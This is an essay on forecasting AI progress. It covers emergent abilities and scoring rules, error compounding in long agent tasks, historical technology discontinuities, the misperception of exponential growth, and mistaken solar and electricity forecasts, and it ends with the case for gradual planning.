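Algorithms could also improve more slowly than the old trend, which relied on rapid growth in both researchers and chips. Spending on chips will probably reach a ceiling in the 2030s. If the number of researchers then stopped growing, compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, and AI contributed nothing to research, the equation with a and b at 0.5 implies that algorithmic efficiency would grow 1.4-fold a year, doubling about every two years instead of every eight months.

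A forecaster can give each of these cases a probability and publish the separate results alongside the average. With equal weights on the three rows, the chance by 2034 is 64 percent, only six points above the original forecast, so the average shows little of the disagreement about when the capability will arrive. After reading METR's report, Davidson thought that whether the loop would be strong enough to keep accelerating with fixed compute "could go either way". Even if it isn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

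## Judging whether a capability could arrive suddenly

A forecaster can predict the overall trend in AI correctly, including any speed-up from research done by AI, and still be surprised by a particular capability. Such a surprise can have four causes, and each calls for a different forecast.

| Cause | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real jump | The ability itself improves abruptly | Nuclear weapons, compared with earlier explosives |
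| Scoring rule | The ability improves steadily, but the test gives no credit until the whole answer is right | Adding long numbers |
| Usefulness threshold | The ability improves steadily until it is good enough for some purpose | The first aircraft with enough range to cross the Atlantic |
| Late discovery | The ability already existed, but nobody had tested for it properly | An agent that runs out of computing budget halfway through a long task |

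### Emergent abilities and the scoring dispute

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected dozens of cases. On one test of simple arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and then their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much compute before their scores rose. Extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either rise.

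Performance that stays flat as models grow may still improve at a larger scale. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance.

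In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has L digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

If errors in each digit are independent, raising a model's per-digit accuracy from 50 to 70 to 90 percent lifts its chance of getting a five-digit answer entirely right from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. Over the same range, the average number of wrong digits falls in equal steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic, where the jump disappeared when they gave credit for nearly correct answers.

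Tests with few questions make the jumps look sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.5 percent has a 78 percent chance of scoring zero on 50 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the sudden jumps in performance that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of these jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other requiring the model to rank the right option first. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tests use those rules. The paper offers better evidence that the scoring rules produced the jumps by rescoring the same LaMDA answers using the probability the model gave to each option, which made the jumps disappear.

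But some jumps remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied probability-based scores to two large sets of exam questions and still found no improvement until the model's loss fell below a certain point. Wei and colleagues had also checked the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks. It improved while accuracy was still near chance, but they could not use it to predict when accuracy would rise. Forecasters need to predict that rise whether or not it counts as "emergent".

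Luck in training may explain some of the remaining jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the models split into two groups, those that had learned to add numbers longer than any in their training data and those that had not. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained when the models were scored on a continuous scale, so the split was not produced by all-or-nothing scoring.

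Models with a single layer never learned the skill, which suggests that there is also a true minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. If large models behave the same way, a developer that trains one big model per generation is drawing once from a distribution, and the best possible forecast is a probability that the next model will have the ability. Zhao and colleagues could not test this at full scale. They instead reset the last layers of language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained them further.

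### Predicting gains from scores near zero

Many forecasts predict loss from compute and then test scores from loss, and the second step often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, scores were noisy or flat, rose abruptly, or fell as models improved. For some tasks, the shape of the trend differed between two studies that had set up the same test differently.

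A method from November 2026 does better by making the test easier in small steps. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution, for example with half of its words hidden. They measured accuracy at many hint levels and fitted a single S-curve to all the results:

accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c)

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. Setting H to zero and C to the value for a larger model gives a forecast for that model on the original test.

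They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with one recipe at twelve levels of compute. On school-level word problems, Delphi models scored close to zero until about 10^22 FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, models with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7 percent, so the small models provided a trend to extend. In the most accurate version, a stronger model that had the solution helped choose each word. This version used models of at most 10^20 FLOP to predict the score of a model with 1,000 times as much compute, and came within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9 percent. An ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. Across all model families and tests in the study, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

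This is good evidence that a score of zero can hide a predictable trend. But the method needs a correct worked solution to every problem, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved. It is also less accurate when luck in training affects the results. The average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when most levels of compute had one training run instead of several.

A curve fitted to one training recipe also cannot be used to predict the effects of a new one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) evaluates ways of estimating a model's ability from its transcripts on benchmarks that have become too easy. Estimators developed before reasoning models existed underestimated those models' abilities.

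Developers face a related problem when they choose which model to turn into a coding agent, because a model fresh from pretraining often cannot operate the tools. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), by researchers from NVIDIA and two universities, tests such models using successful runs by finished agents. Across ten pairs of unfinished and finished models, its three tests ranked the unfinished models in nearly the same order as the finished agents' coding scores. This ranking helps a developer pick the most promising model, but a forecaster cannot use it to predict when any model will be good enough.

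### A 500-step task

Suppose a job takes 500 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the job with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the probability is 61 percent.

| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success on the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 8% |
| 99.75% | 2.5 | 29% |
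| 99.875% | 1.25 | 54% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 61% |

The error rate halves three times over the first four rows. If each halving takes seven months, the agent goes from almost always failing to succeeding more than half the time in 21 months, even though the error rate falls at a constant pace. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small gains in accuracy per step can produce large gains in the length of task a model can complete. At 99 percent accuracy per step, an agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, 693 steps.

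The arithmetic is the same as in Schaeffer and colleagues' argument. But while an examiner can choose to give partial credit, a customer needs a program that works, so the jump in the program's value is real even if the underlying ability improved smoothly.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that an error on one step has no bearing on the next. Schaeffer and colleagues state in a footnote that independence does not hold even for the digits of a sum. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that accuracy changes over the course of a long task and that models may correct their own mistakes. Each departure from the assumption can change the result a great deal:

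- If the agent finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, 99 percent accuracy works like 99.9 percent. Success rises from 0.7 to 61 percent without any improvement in the first attempt at each step.
- If half of all jobs allow 99.9 percent accuracy and the other half only 98.1 percent, the average is still 99 percent. But the agent now completes 30 percent of jobs instead of 0.7 percent.
- If the agent always fails at one particular step and never at the other 499, its average accuracy is 99.8 percent. The formula predicts 37 percent success, but the true figure is zero until a new model masters that step, and then it is 100 percent.

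GPT-5 always succeeded at some of METR's tasks of about two hours and always failed at others. If every step were equally hard, its success rates on these tasks would have been similar. The average success rate over many tasks should therefore rise more gradually than in the table, while success on a single task may change abruptly.

### Discovering an ability late

A model may be able to do a task long before anyone sees it succeed. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. Tasks that take people longer needed more tokens. A tester who sets the same token budget for every task therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure on them may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular,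 reports higher success rates with larger budgets.

Testers can look for a model's hidden abilities, a practice AISI calls capability elicitation. They can give the model better prompts and tools, keep the best of several attempts, have copies of it criticize each other's work, or train it a little further. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) distinguishes training that brings out an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. Bringing out an existing ability may take very little data and computing, so people with few resources might manage it. If training on a few examples produces a large gain, the forecaster should consider dating the ability to the model's release instead of to the test.

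### Jumps in past technologies

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examines how often technology has jumped ahead of its past trend. It measures a discontinuity by how many years early a level of progress arrived. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 today, 100 years of progress at the old rate have arrived in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years, large if at least 100, and robust if it clearly departs from a well-defined past trend.

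The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial discontinuities across 20 of them. Of these discontinuities, 39 were large, but only ten events produced one that was both large and robust. Because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, these counts give a loose upper bound on how often they occur in technology in general. Large, robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.1 percent per trend per year, or about 2.4 percent over 24 years.

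Some of the ten events were real jumps. In about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Other events came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that early aircraft were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. By the first nonstop crossing, in 1919, aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped 351 years ahead of the trend. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead.

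Someone could have predicted that jump from the speed and range of aircraft, but not from the record for crossing the Atlantic alone. For AI, this means following a new method while it is still worse than the old one.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany a change in the growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards instead of a return to the old trend.

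The size of a jump also depends on the curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that grew faster than exponentially. Several curves fit METR's time horizons equally well, so forecasters could disagree about whether a surprising new model was a jump.

The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no substantial discontinuity. This offers limited reassurance, because measuring jumps in years of progress sets a very high bar for fast trends. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by more than 100,000. A model two years ahead of that trend could do tasks about eleven times as long as expected, yet AI Impacts would not count this as a substantial discontinuity.

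### Mathematics in 2026

AI's results in mathematics are a good test of foresight because people had already recorded their expectations. In the 2023 survey, for example, AI researchers estimated that it would be 22 years before AI could prove theorems worthy of the top journals.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The proof arrived in about an eighth of the time the survey had predicted. In July, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude solved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

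The Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about a function closely tied to the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

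Benchmarks gave more warning than the survey. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge that in February gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by June, four AI systems had between them earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems in a second round. But an exam score cannot exceed 100 percent, and nobody had a way to use one to predict when AI would solve an open problem.

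Even in the summer, experts' impressions were a poor guide to the next few months. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians" and mentioned that Anthropic had just published Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, Claude and Alpöge had the proof.

A usefulness threshold fits most of this record. A proof with a gap proves nothing, so all-or-nothing scoring is inherent to mathematics. Nature reported that on some of the June problems the systems had the right overall approach but failed to complete the details. A small gain in reliability could turn such near misses into proofs. Open problems add a second threshold, because people have already tried and failed to solve them. AI could improve for years without solving any of them, then solve several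 within months once it surpassed the best human attempts, in the same way that aircraft overtook ships.

The other causes probably contributed. Training for reasoning had sped up progress in mathematics since 2024, which was a real change in the trend. Larger budgets may have revealed what models could already do, since OpenAI spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem. Late discovery is a weaker explanation for the Riemann hypothesis, because Claude had already tried it in August. A better model, more computing or better guidance from Alpöge could each have made the difference by November, and outsiders can't yet tell which did.

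A forecaster who followed First Proof could reasonably have expected AI to solve some well-known problem in 2026, but had little basis for naming the Riemann hypothesis, so such forecasts should cover a class of problems rather than a single one. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, told Nature that the unsolved June problems tended to be further from the existing literature. That distance helps identify which problems are likely to take longer.

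Other uses of mathematics have their own thresholds. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so people know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. In the summer, The Algorithmic Bridge quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that his company's model was not building new branches of mathematics. No test score tracks that ability, so it could arrive with even less warning.

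### Questions to ask about a particular capability

1. Does the task really require every step to be right, or is that only how the test scores it? If it is only the test, look for a version that gives partial credit.
2. Do weaker models succeed when they get hints or many attempts? If so, fit a trend to those results before concluding that there is none.
3. How many attempts lie behind a score of zero? No successes in 100 independent attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of about 3 percent.
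4. What success rate does the intended use require, and how fast is the error rate falling? Work out how many halvings remain. If the answer is two or three, the capability could arrive within a year or two.
5. Does one step fail every time? If so, the average error rate is misleading, and the forecast should focus on when a model will master that step.
6. When did someone last test the best model with good tools, a large budget and some extra training? The older the test, the more likely it is that the ability already exists.
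7. Is a new method improving faster than the established one from a lower level? Estimate when they will cross, and check whether something else, as range did for aircraft, is holding the new method back.
8. Has the training method changed since the data behind the forecast? If it has, fit the newer models separately and widen the error range.

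## Why straight-line plans fail

A straight-line plan can go wrong in two ways. The planner may assume that a quantity will grow by the same amount every year when it is growing by the same percentage. Or the planner may commit to a fixed sequence of steps based on one forecast, with no way to change them. A better forecast corrects the first mistake but does little for a plan that works only if the forecast is right. In the 1970s, US electricity companies expected exponential growth, based on decades of data, and lost billions of dollars because they had committed to that forecast.

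### Equal gains and doublings

Suppose a quantity doubled last year, from 0.5 to 1. A planner who expects the same gain every year predicts 3.5 in five years, but if the quantity keeps doubling every year, it will reach 32. Now suppose another quantity doubles every four months, so it rose from 0.125 to 1 last year. Equal yearly gains would take it to about 5.4 in five years, while continued doubling would take it to about 33,000.

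Revising the forecast every year makes the error harder to notice. If a quantity doubles yearly and has just risen from 0.5 to 1, a planner who adds the latest yearly gain predicts 1.5 for next year, and the result is 2. The planner then predicts 3 for the year after, and the result is 4. Each one-year forecast is 25 percent too low, which may seem tolerable, but the original five-year forecast is 89 percent too low.

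METR's time horizons show how large the error can be for AI. Between early 2019 and early 2023, the longest horizon rose from a few seconds to about three and a half minutes. At the same yearly gain, it would have reached about six minutes by February 2026, when METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the low end of METR's wide interval, 5.3 hours, is more than 50 times the straight-line figure.

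Assuming equal yearly gains is harmless when growth is slow. A quantity growing 2 percent a year reaches 1.22 times its starting level after ten years, compared with 1.20 if it repeats its first-year gain every year. Planners who work with population or energy demand can use straight lines throughout their careers without being badly wrong.

### How people misjudge exponential growth

In an early experiment, published in 1975 as *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an exponentially growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Often two thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value.

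One series of this kind runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with each number about 2.7 times the last. Five steps later it reaches 22,026. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe a formula that fits people's answers. If the quantity really grows by a factor of e^b per step, people continue the series as though the factor were

α × e^(βb)

Someone with α and β both equal to 1 would extend the series correctly. In the 1975 results, β was about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. With α at 1 and β at 0.20, a person predicts 402 instead of 22,026. For a quantity that doubles every year, the same person expects a single doubling in five years and predicts 2, which is even lower than the straight line's 3.5. (Some people had an α above 1, which made up part of the difference.)

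Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But later experiments with other designs also found underestimation. Giving people a longer record does not improve their extrapolations (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*).

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that people saw the spread of COVID-19 as roughly linear. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes their three online experiments, run in the United States in mid-March 2020. Participants learned the number of infections and the doubling time, then estimated the numbers for the following 15 days. Taking them through the arithmetic in steps reduced the error,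 and those who had this help were more supportive of social distancing.

The way a forecaster states the growth rate also matters. *Intuition and exponential growth* compares people who saw a daily growth rate with people who saw the equivalent doubling time:

| Question about infections | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
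| Total with slow growth (9% a day, or doubling in 8 days) | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Total with fast growth (26% a day, or doubling in 3 days) | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Effect of slowing fast growth to slow growth | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Doubling times helped people with every question, but most still underestimated the fast growth. They did worst on the effect of slowing it down, the question policymakers most need to answer. People cannot judge the benefit of a delay without seeing how large the quantity would otherwise become.

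Presenting the data differently also helps. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that estimates were much more accurate when people saw the data on a logarithmic scale. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students quantities that shrank exponentially instead of growing, and the best quarter extended them about correctly. Students did even better when asked in which year the quantity would reach a given level. This suggests showing officials the falling price of having AI do a task, and asking them when it will drop below a worker's wage.

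The error also appears outside the laboratory, in household borrowing. Economists call it exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) defines it as the tendency to treat exponential functions as linear when judging them intuitively. The data come from a 1983 survey of about 4,000 US households, described in Stango and Zinman's working paper *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*. The interviewer asked people to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly installments, then asked how much they would pay in total and what interest rate that implied.

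The most common total was $1,200, which is a true annual rate of 35 percent. The rate is higher than the 20 percent many people would give because the buyer repays part of the loan every month and so owes much less than $1,000 on average. More than 99 percent of the errors were underestimates. Even measured against the simple method that gives 20 percent, 3,066 people gave a rate that was too low and only 240 gave one too high.

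Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less. *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (Stango and Zinman, 2007) reports that they also paid 3 to 4 percentage points more interest on loans from lightly regulated lenders, but not significantly more on loans from other lenders. The survey cannot prove that the bias caused the borrowing, but the difference between lenders suggests that requiring lenders to state the interest rate protects people who would misjudge it.

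O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, warn that policymakers may make the same mistake about AI. They then extrapolate METR's time horizon to calculate that AI will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. But a model that can complete tasks 5,000 times as long is not 5,000 times as capable in any sense a planner could use. They acknowledge that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

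### Solar forecasts that were too low

Government forecasters have a poor record on solar power, even though they use models and spreadsheets rather than relying on intuition. In 2006 the US Energy Information Administration expected the country to have about 0.8 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2016. The actual figure was 46 times as high, according to Inside Climate News' *Solar Energy Boom Sets New Records, Shattering Expectations*.

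The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, made a similar error in forecasting solar capacity worldwide. In 2010 it forecast 294 gigawatts by 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. By 2025, five years before that date, the world had 2,393 gigawatts, about eight times the forecast, according to International Renewable Energy Agency data cited in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (Kizhakedath, 2026).

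The researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the IEA's forecasts against the results. The energy analyst Jonathan Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA's main scenario kept the amount of solar capacity added each year roughly constant, so projected total capacity rose in a straight line. Each year the IEA raised the starting point to match the latest data, then again projected roughly constant additions. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports that the IEA's forecast of wind and solar growth in 2022 was 30 percent higher than the one it had published the previous November.

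The IEA's explanation was that its main scenario assumed governments would keep their existing policies, but they kept strengthening them. The IEA's *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* notes that China raised its 2020 solar target from 1.8 gigawatts in 2008 to 105 gigawatts in 2016. A forecaster could not have predicted that increase from the trend in past installations.

Koomey finds this only partly convincing. The cost of solar panels has fallen 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, so even adding the same amount each year would make them much cheaper over two decades. Cheaper panels should then sell better. He also sees no reason for growth to stop at once if governments keep their current policies. He suspects the IEA's model contained arbitrary limits on how much solar power a grid could take.

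The IEA's low forecasts may also have slowed the growth of solar power, which still exceeded them. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) argues that higher projections could have encouraged more investment. Moore's law had the opposite effect, encouraging the growth it predicted.

The IEA's forecasting habits led to wrong projections for a fast-growing quantity but worked much better for slower-growing ones. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who examined its outlooks from 1993 to 2022, write in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

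Exponential growth would not have been a safe assumption every year either. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData expects solar additions to fall in 2026, for the first time since 2018, because of policy changes in China, the United States and Pakistan. It expects a recovery from 2027. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the IEA's latest forecast is for 3.6 terawatts of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031. That averages 600 gigawatts a year, about what the world installed in 2024, so the IEA is again forecasting flat annual additions, though this time it could be right.

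### Electricity forecasts that were too high

From the end of the Second World War to the early 1970s, US electricity use grew about 7 percent a year, doubling every decade. Utilities had more than 20 years of steady data, a longer record than any AI forecaster has, and they extended the trend. Then the 1973 oil crisis raised energy prices, the economy slowed, and customers began to save power. Over the next ten years, demand grew roughly 2.5 percent a year.

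Growth of 7 percent a year would have nearly doubled demand over that decade, but actual growth of 2.5 percent raised it by only 28 percent. A utility that built for 7 percent growth would have had about 50 percent more capacity than it needed.

The industry did notice, and each year its reliability council, NERC, published a new ten-year forecast that was usually lower than the last but still too high. Plotted together, the forecasts spread out above actual demand like the ribs of a fan. Nelson, Peck and Uhler later examined them in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (1989). Hoekstra's solar chart has the same pattern upside down. In both cases the forecasters corrected the starting point every year but were slow to correct the growth rate.

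Large power plants took about a decade to build, so utilities had started many before the slowdown was clear. They eventually canceled more than 100 of the nuclear reactors they had ordered. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, began building five reactors at once and finished only one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history at the time.

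An error range that allowed shocks to accumulate would have shown the utilities that demand could fall well below the trend. But a utility with five reactors under construction could have done little with that information. It needed a way to build less if demand grew slowly, such as smaller plants or later commitments, and these would have cost more if the forecast had been right.

### What happens between five-yearly reviews

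Governments and companies often review their plans every few years, and the doubling time determines how much can change between reviews. The table compares a five-year review cycle with the time it takes to pass a law, complete a degree and build a power plant. Its columns use Moore's doubling time of two years and METR's doubling times for the time horizon, which are seven months over the long run and 3.6 months recently.

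| Process | Duration | Doublings at 2 years | Doublings at 7 months | Doublings at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year review cycle | 60 months | 2.5 | 8.6 | 16.7 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 1.6 | 5.6 | 10.8 |
| Four-year degree | 48 months | 2 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor in Georgia, from start of construction to operation | 124 months | 5.2 | 17.7 | 34.4 |

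A quantity that doubles at the pace of Moore's law grows about sixfold between reviews, and a plan with a generous margin might still work. The quantity grows 380-fold if it doubles every seven months, and about 100,000-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. In that last case, the plan would have to cover AI systems that the planners could not test or even describe.

Reviewing more often helps, but only up to a point. If a problem appears just after a five-yearly review, officials may not consider it for 60 months, and passing a law like the AI Act then takes another 39. The total is 99 months, or about 14 doublings at seven months each. Yearly reviews would cut that to 51 months, or about seven doublings, but 39 of those months would still go to passing the law.

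The EU's AI Act shows how a plan can fall behind AI development. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they added such rules before the Act entered into force in August 2024. The final text presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest runs in 2023. By the time the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, in August 2025, xAI had released Grok 4, which took about 50 times that threshold to train.

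Students face the same difficulty, and changing a degree halfway through is harder than amending a bill. Someone who began a four-year computing course in September 2022 chose it before ChatGPT existed. By the time they graduated in 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

These comparisons apply only to plans that depend on what AI can do. A power company planning for data centers needs to forecast electricity demand, which grows much more slowly than time horizons. Epoch AI found that the power drawn by the largest training runs grew 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would still double more than ten times during a ten-year construction project. Growth almost certainly won't continue at that rate for so long, and the company has to decide now whether to build for the years before it stops or the years after.

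### The record of long-range technology forecasts

These risks are harder to accept because long-range forecasts are often wrong. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) checked 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener said in 1967 were "very likely" by the end of the century. Fewer than half had arrived on time. If "very likely" meant a probability of 80 percent, Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. About 80 percent of their computing and communications forecasts were right, however, which Albright linked to steady trends in the underlying technology.

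Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, also found that forecasts about computing did better. They assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and judged the overall accuracy quite high. Forecasts of technologies for gathering and processing information were more accurate than forecasts of those with physical effects, such as new weapons. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone forecasting computing power, but most of the forecasts in both studies covered decades when Moore's law held, so they cannot show how well people forecast computing when its main trend breaks.

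Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared forecasting methods in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*. Quantitative methods, such as extending trends, gave the most accurate dates. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen at all. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late, so a planner cannot correct a long-range forecast by always moving the date in one direction.

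Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, later examined longer-range predictions in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). All of this research has the same trouble scoring forecasts. Many old forecasts are so vague that researchers have to decide what they meant, and because they already know the outcome, they may read them generously. They can leave out the vague ones, but the people who wrote precisely may also have been better forecasters. If a predicted event has not happened yet, researchers can count the forecast as a miss but cannot measure how many years it was off.

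In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check whether things they considered 70 percent likely happened 70 percent of the time. Most studies also didn't compare the forecasts with those of a simple method. A forecast in 1970 that computers would be faster in 2000 was correct, but anyone could have made it. Success rates such as Albright's 80 percent therefore show that some fields are easier to forecast than others, but not how skilled the forecasters were.

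### The case for gradual plans

The best defense of gradual planning is that planners usually care about AI's effects, which may spread slowly even if AI improves fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capability. A hospital that buys a better AI model still has to redesign its work, train its staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy its regulators. These steps don't get faster when the model's time horizon doubles.

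The standard historical example is electricity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly US factories adopted electric motors. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power. They took about another 20 years to reach half. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained more when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor, which often meant waiting until they needed a new building.

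Global call center employment has fallen slowly, even though answering customers' questions is among the easiest jobs to hand to a language model. In October, Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, a fall of less than 2 percent a year. Over the same 34 months, time horizons would have doubled about eight times at METR's 131-day rate. In the Philippines, the industry association says its companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* A forecast of call center jobs based on a time horizon trend would have been far less accurate than one that assumed no change.

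This is a strong argument against planning for sudden mass unemployment on the basis of benchmark scores alone, but it is weaker for effects that do not require wide adoption. One criminal group with a capable model can attack thousands of companies that have never bought any AI. An AI company can also adopt its own models within days, and if they speed up its research, slow adoption elsewhere will not prevent that. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, take the automation of AI research seriously and call for institutional reform.

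Slow institutions also make it more important to start early. If a country needs eight years to build a retraining system, it has to begin eight years before workers need it, even if the job losses are gradual.

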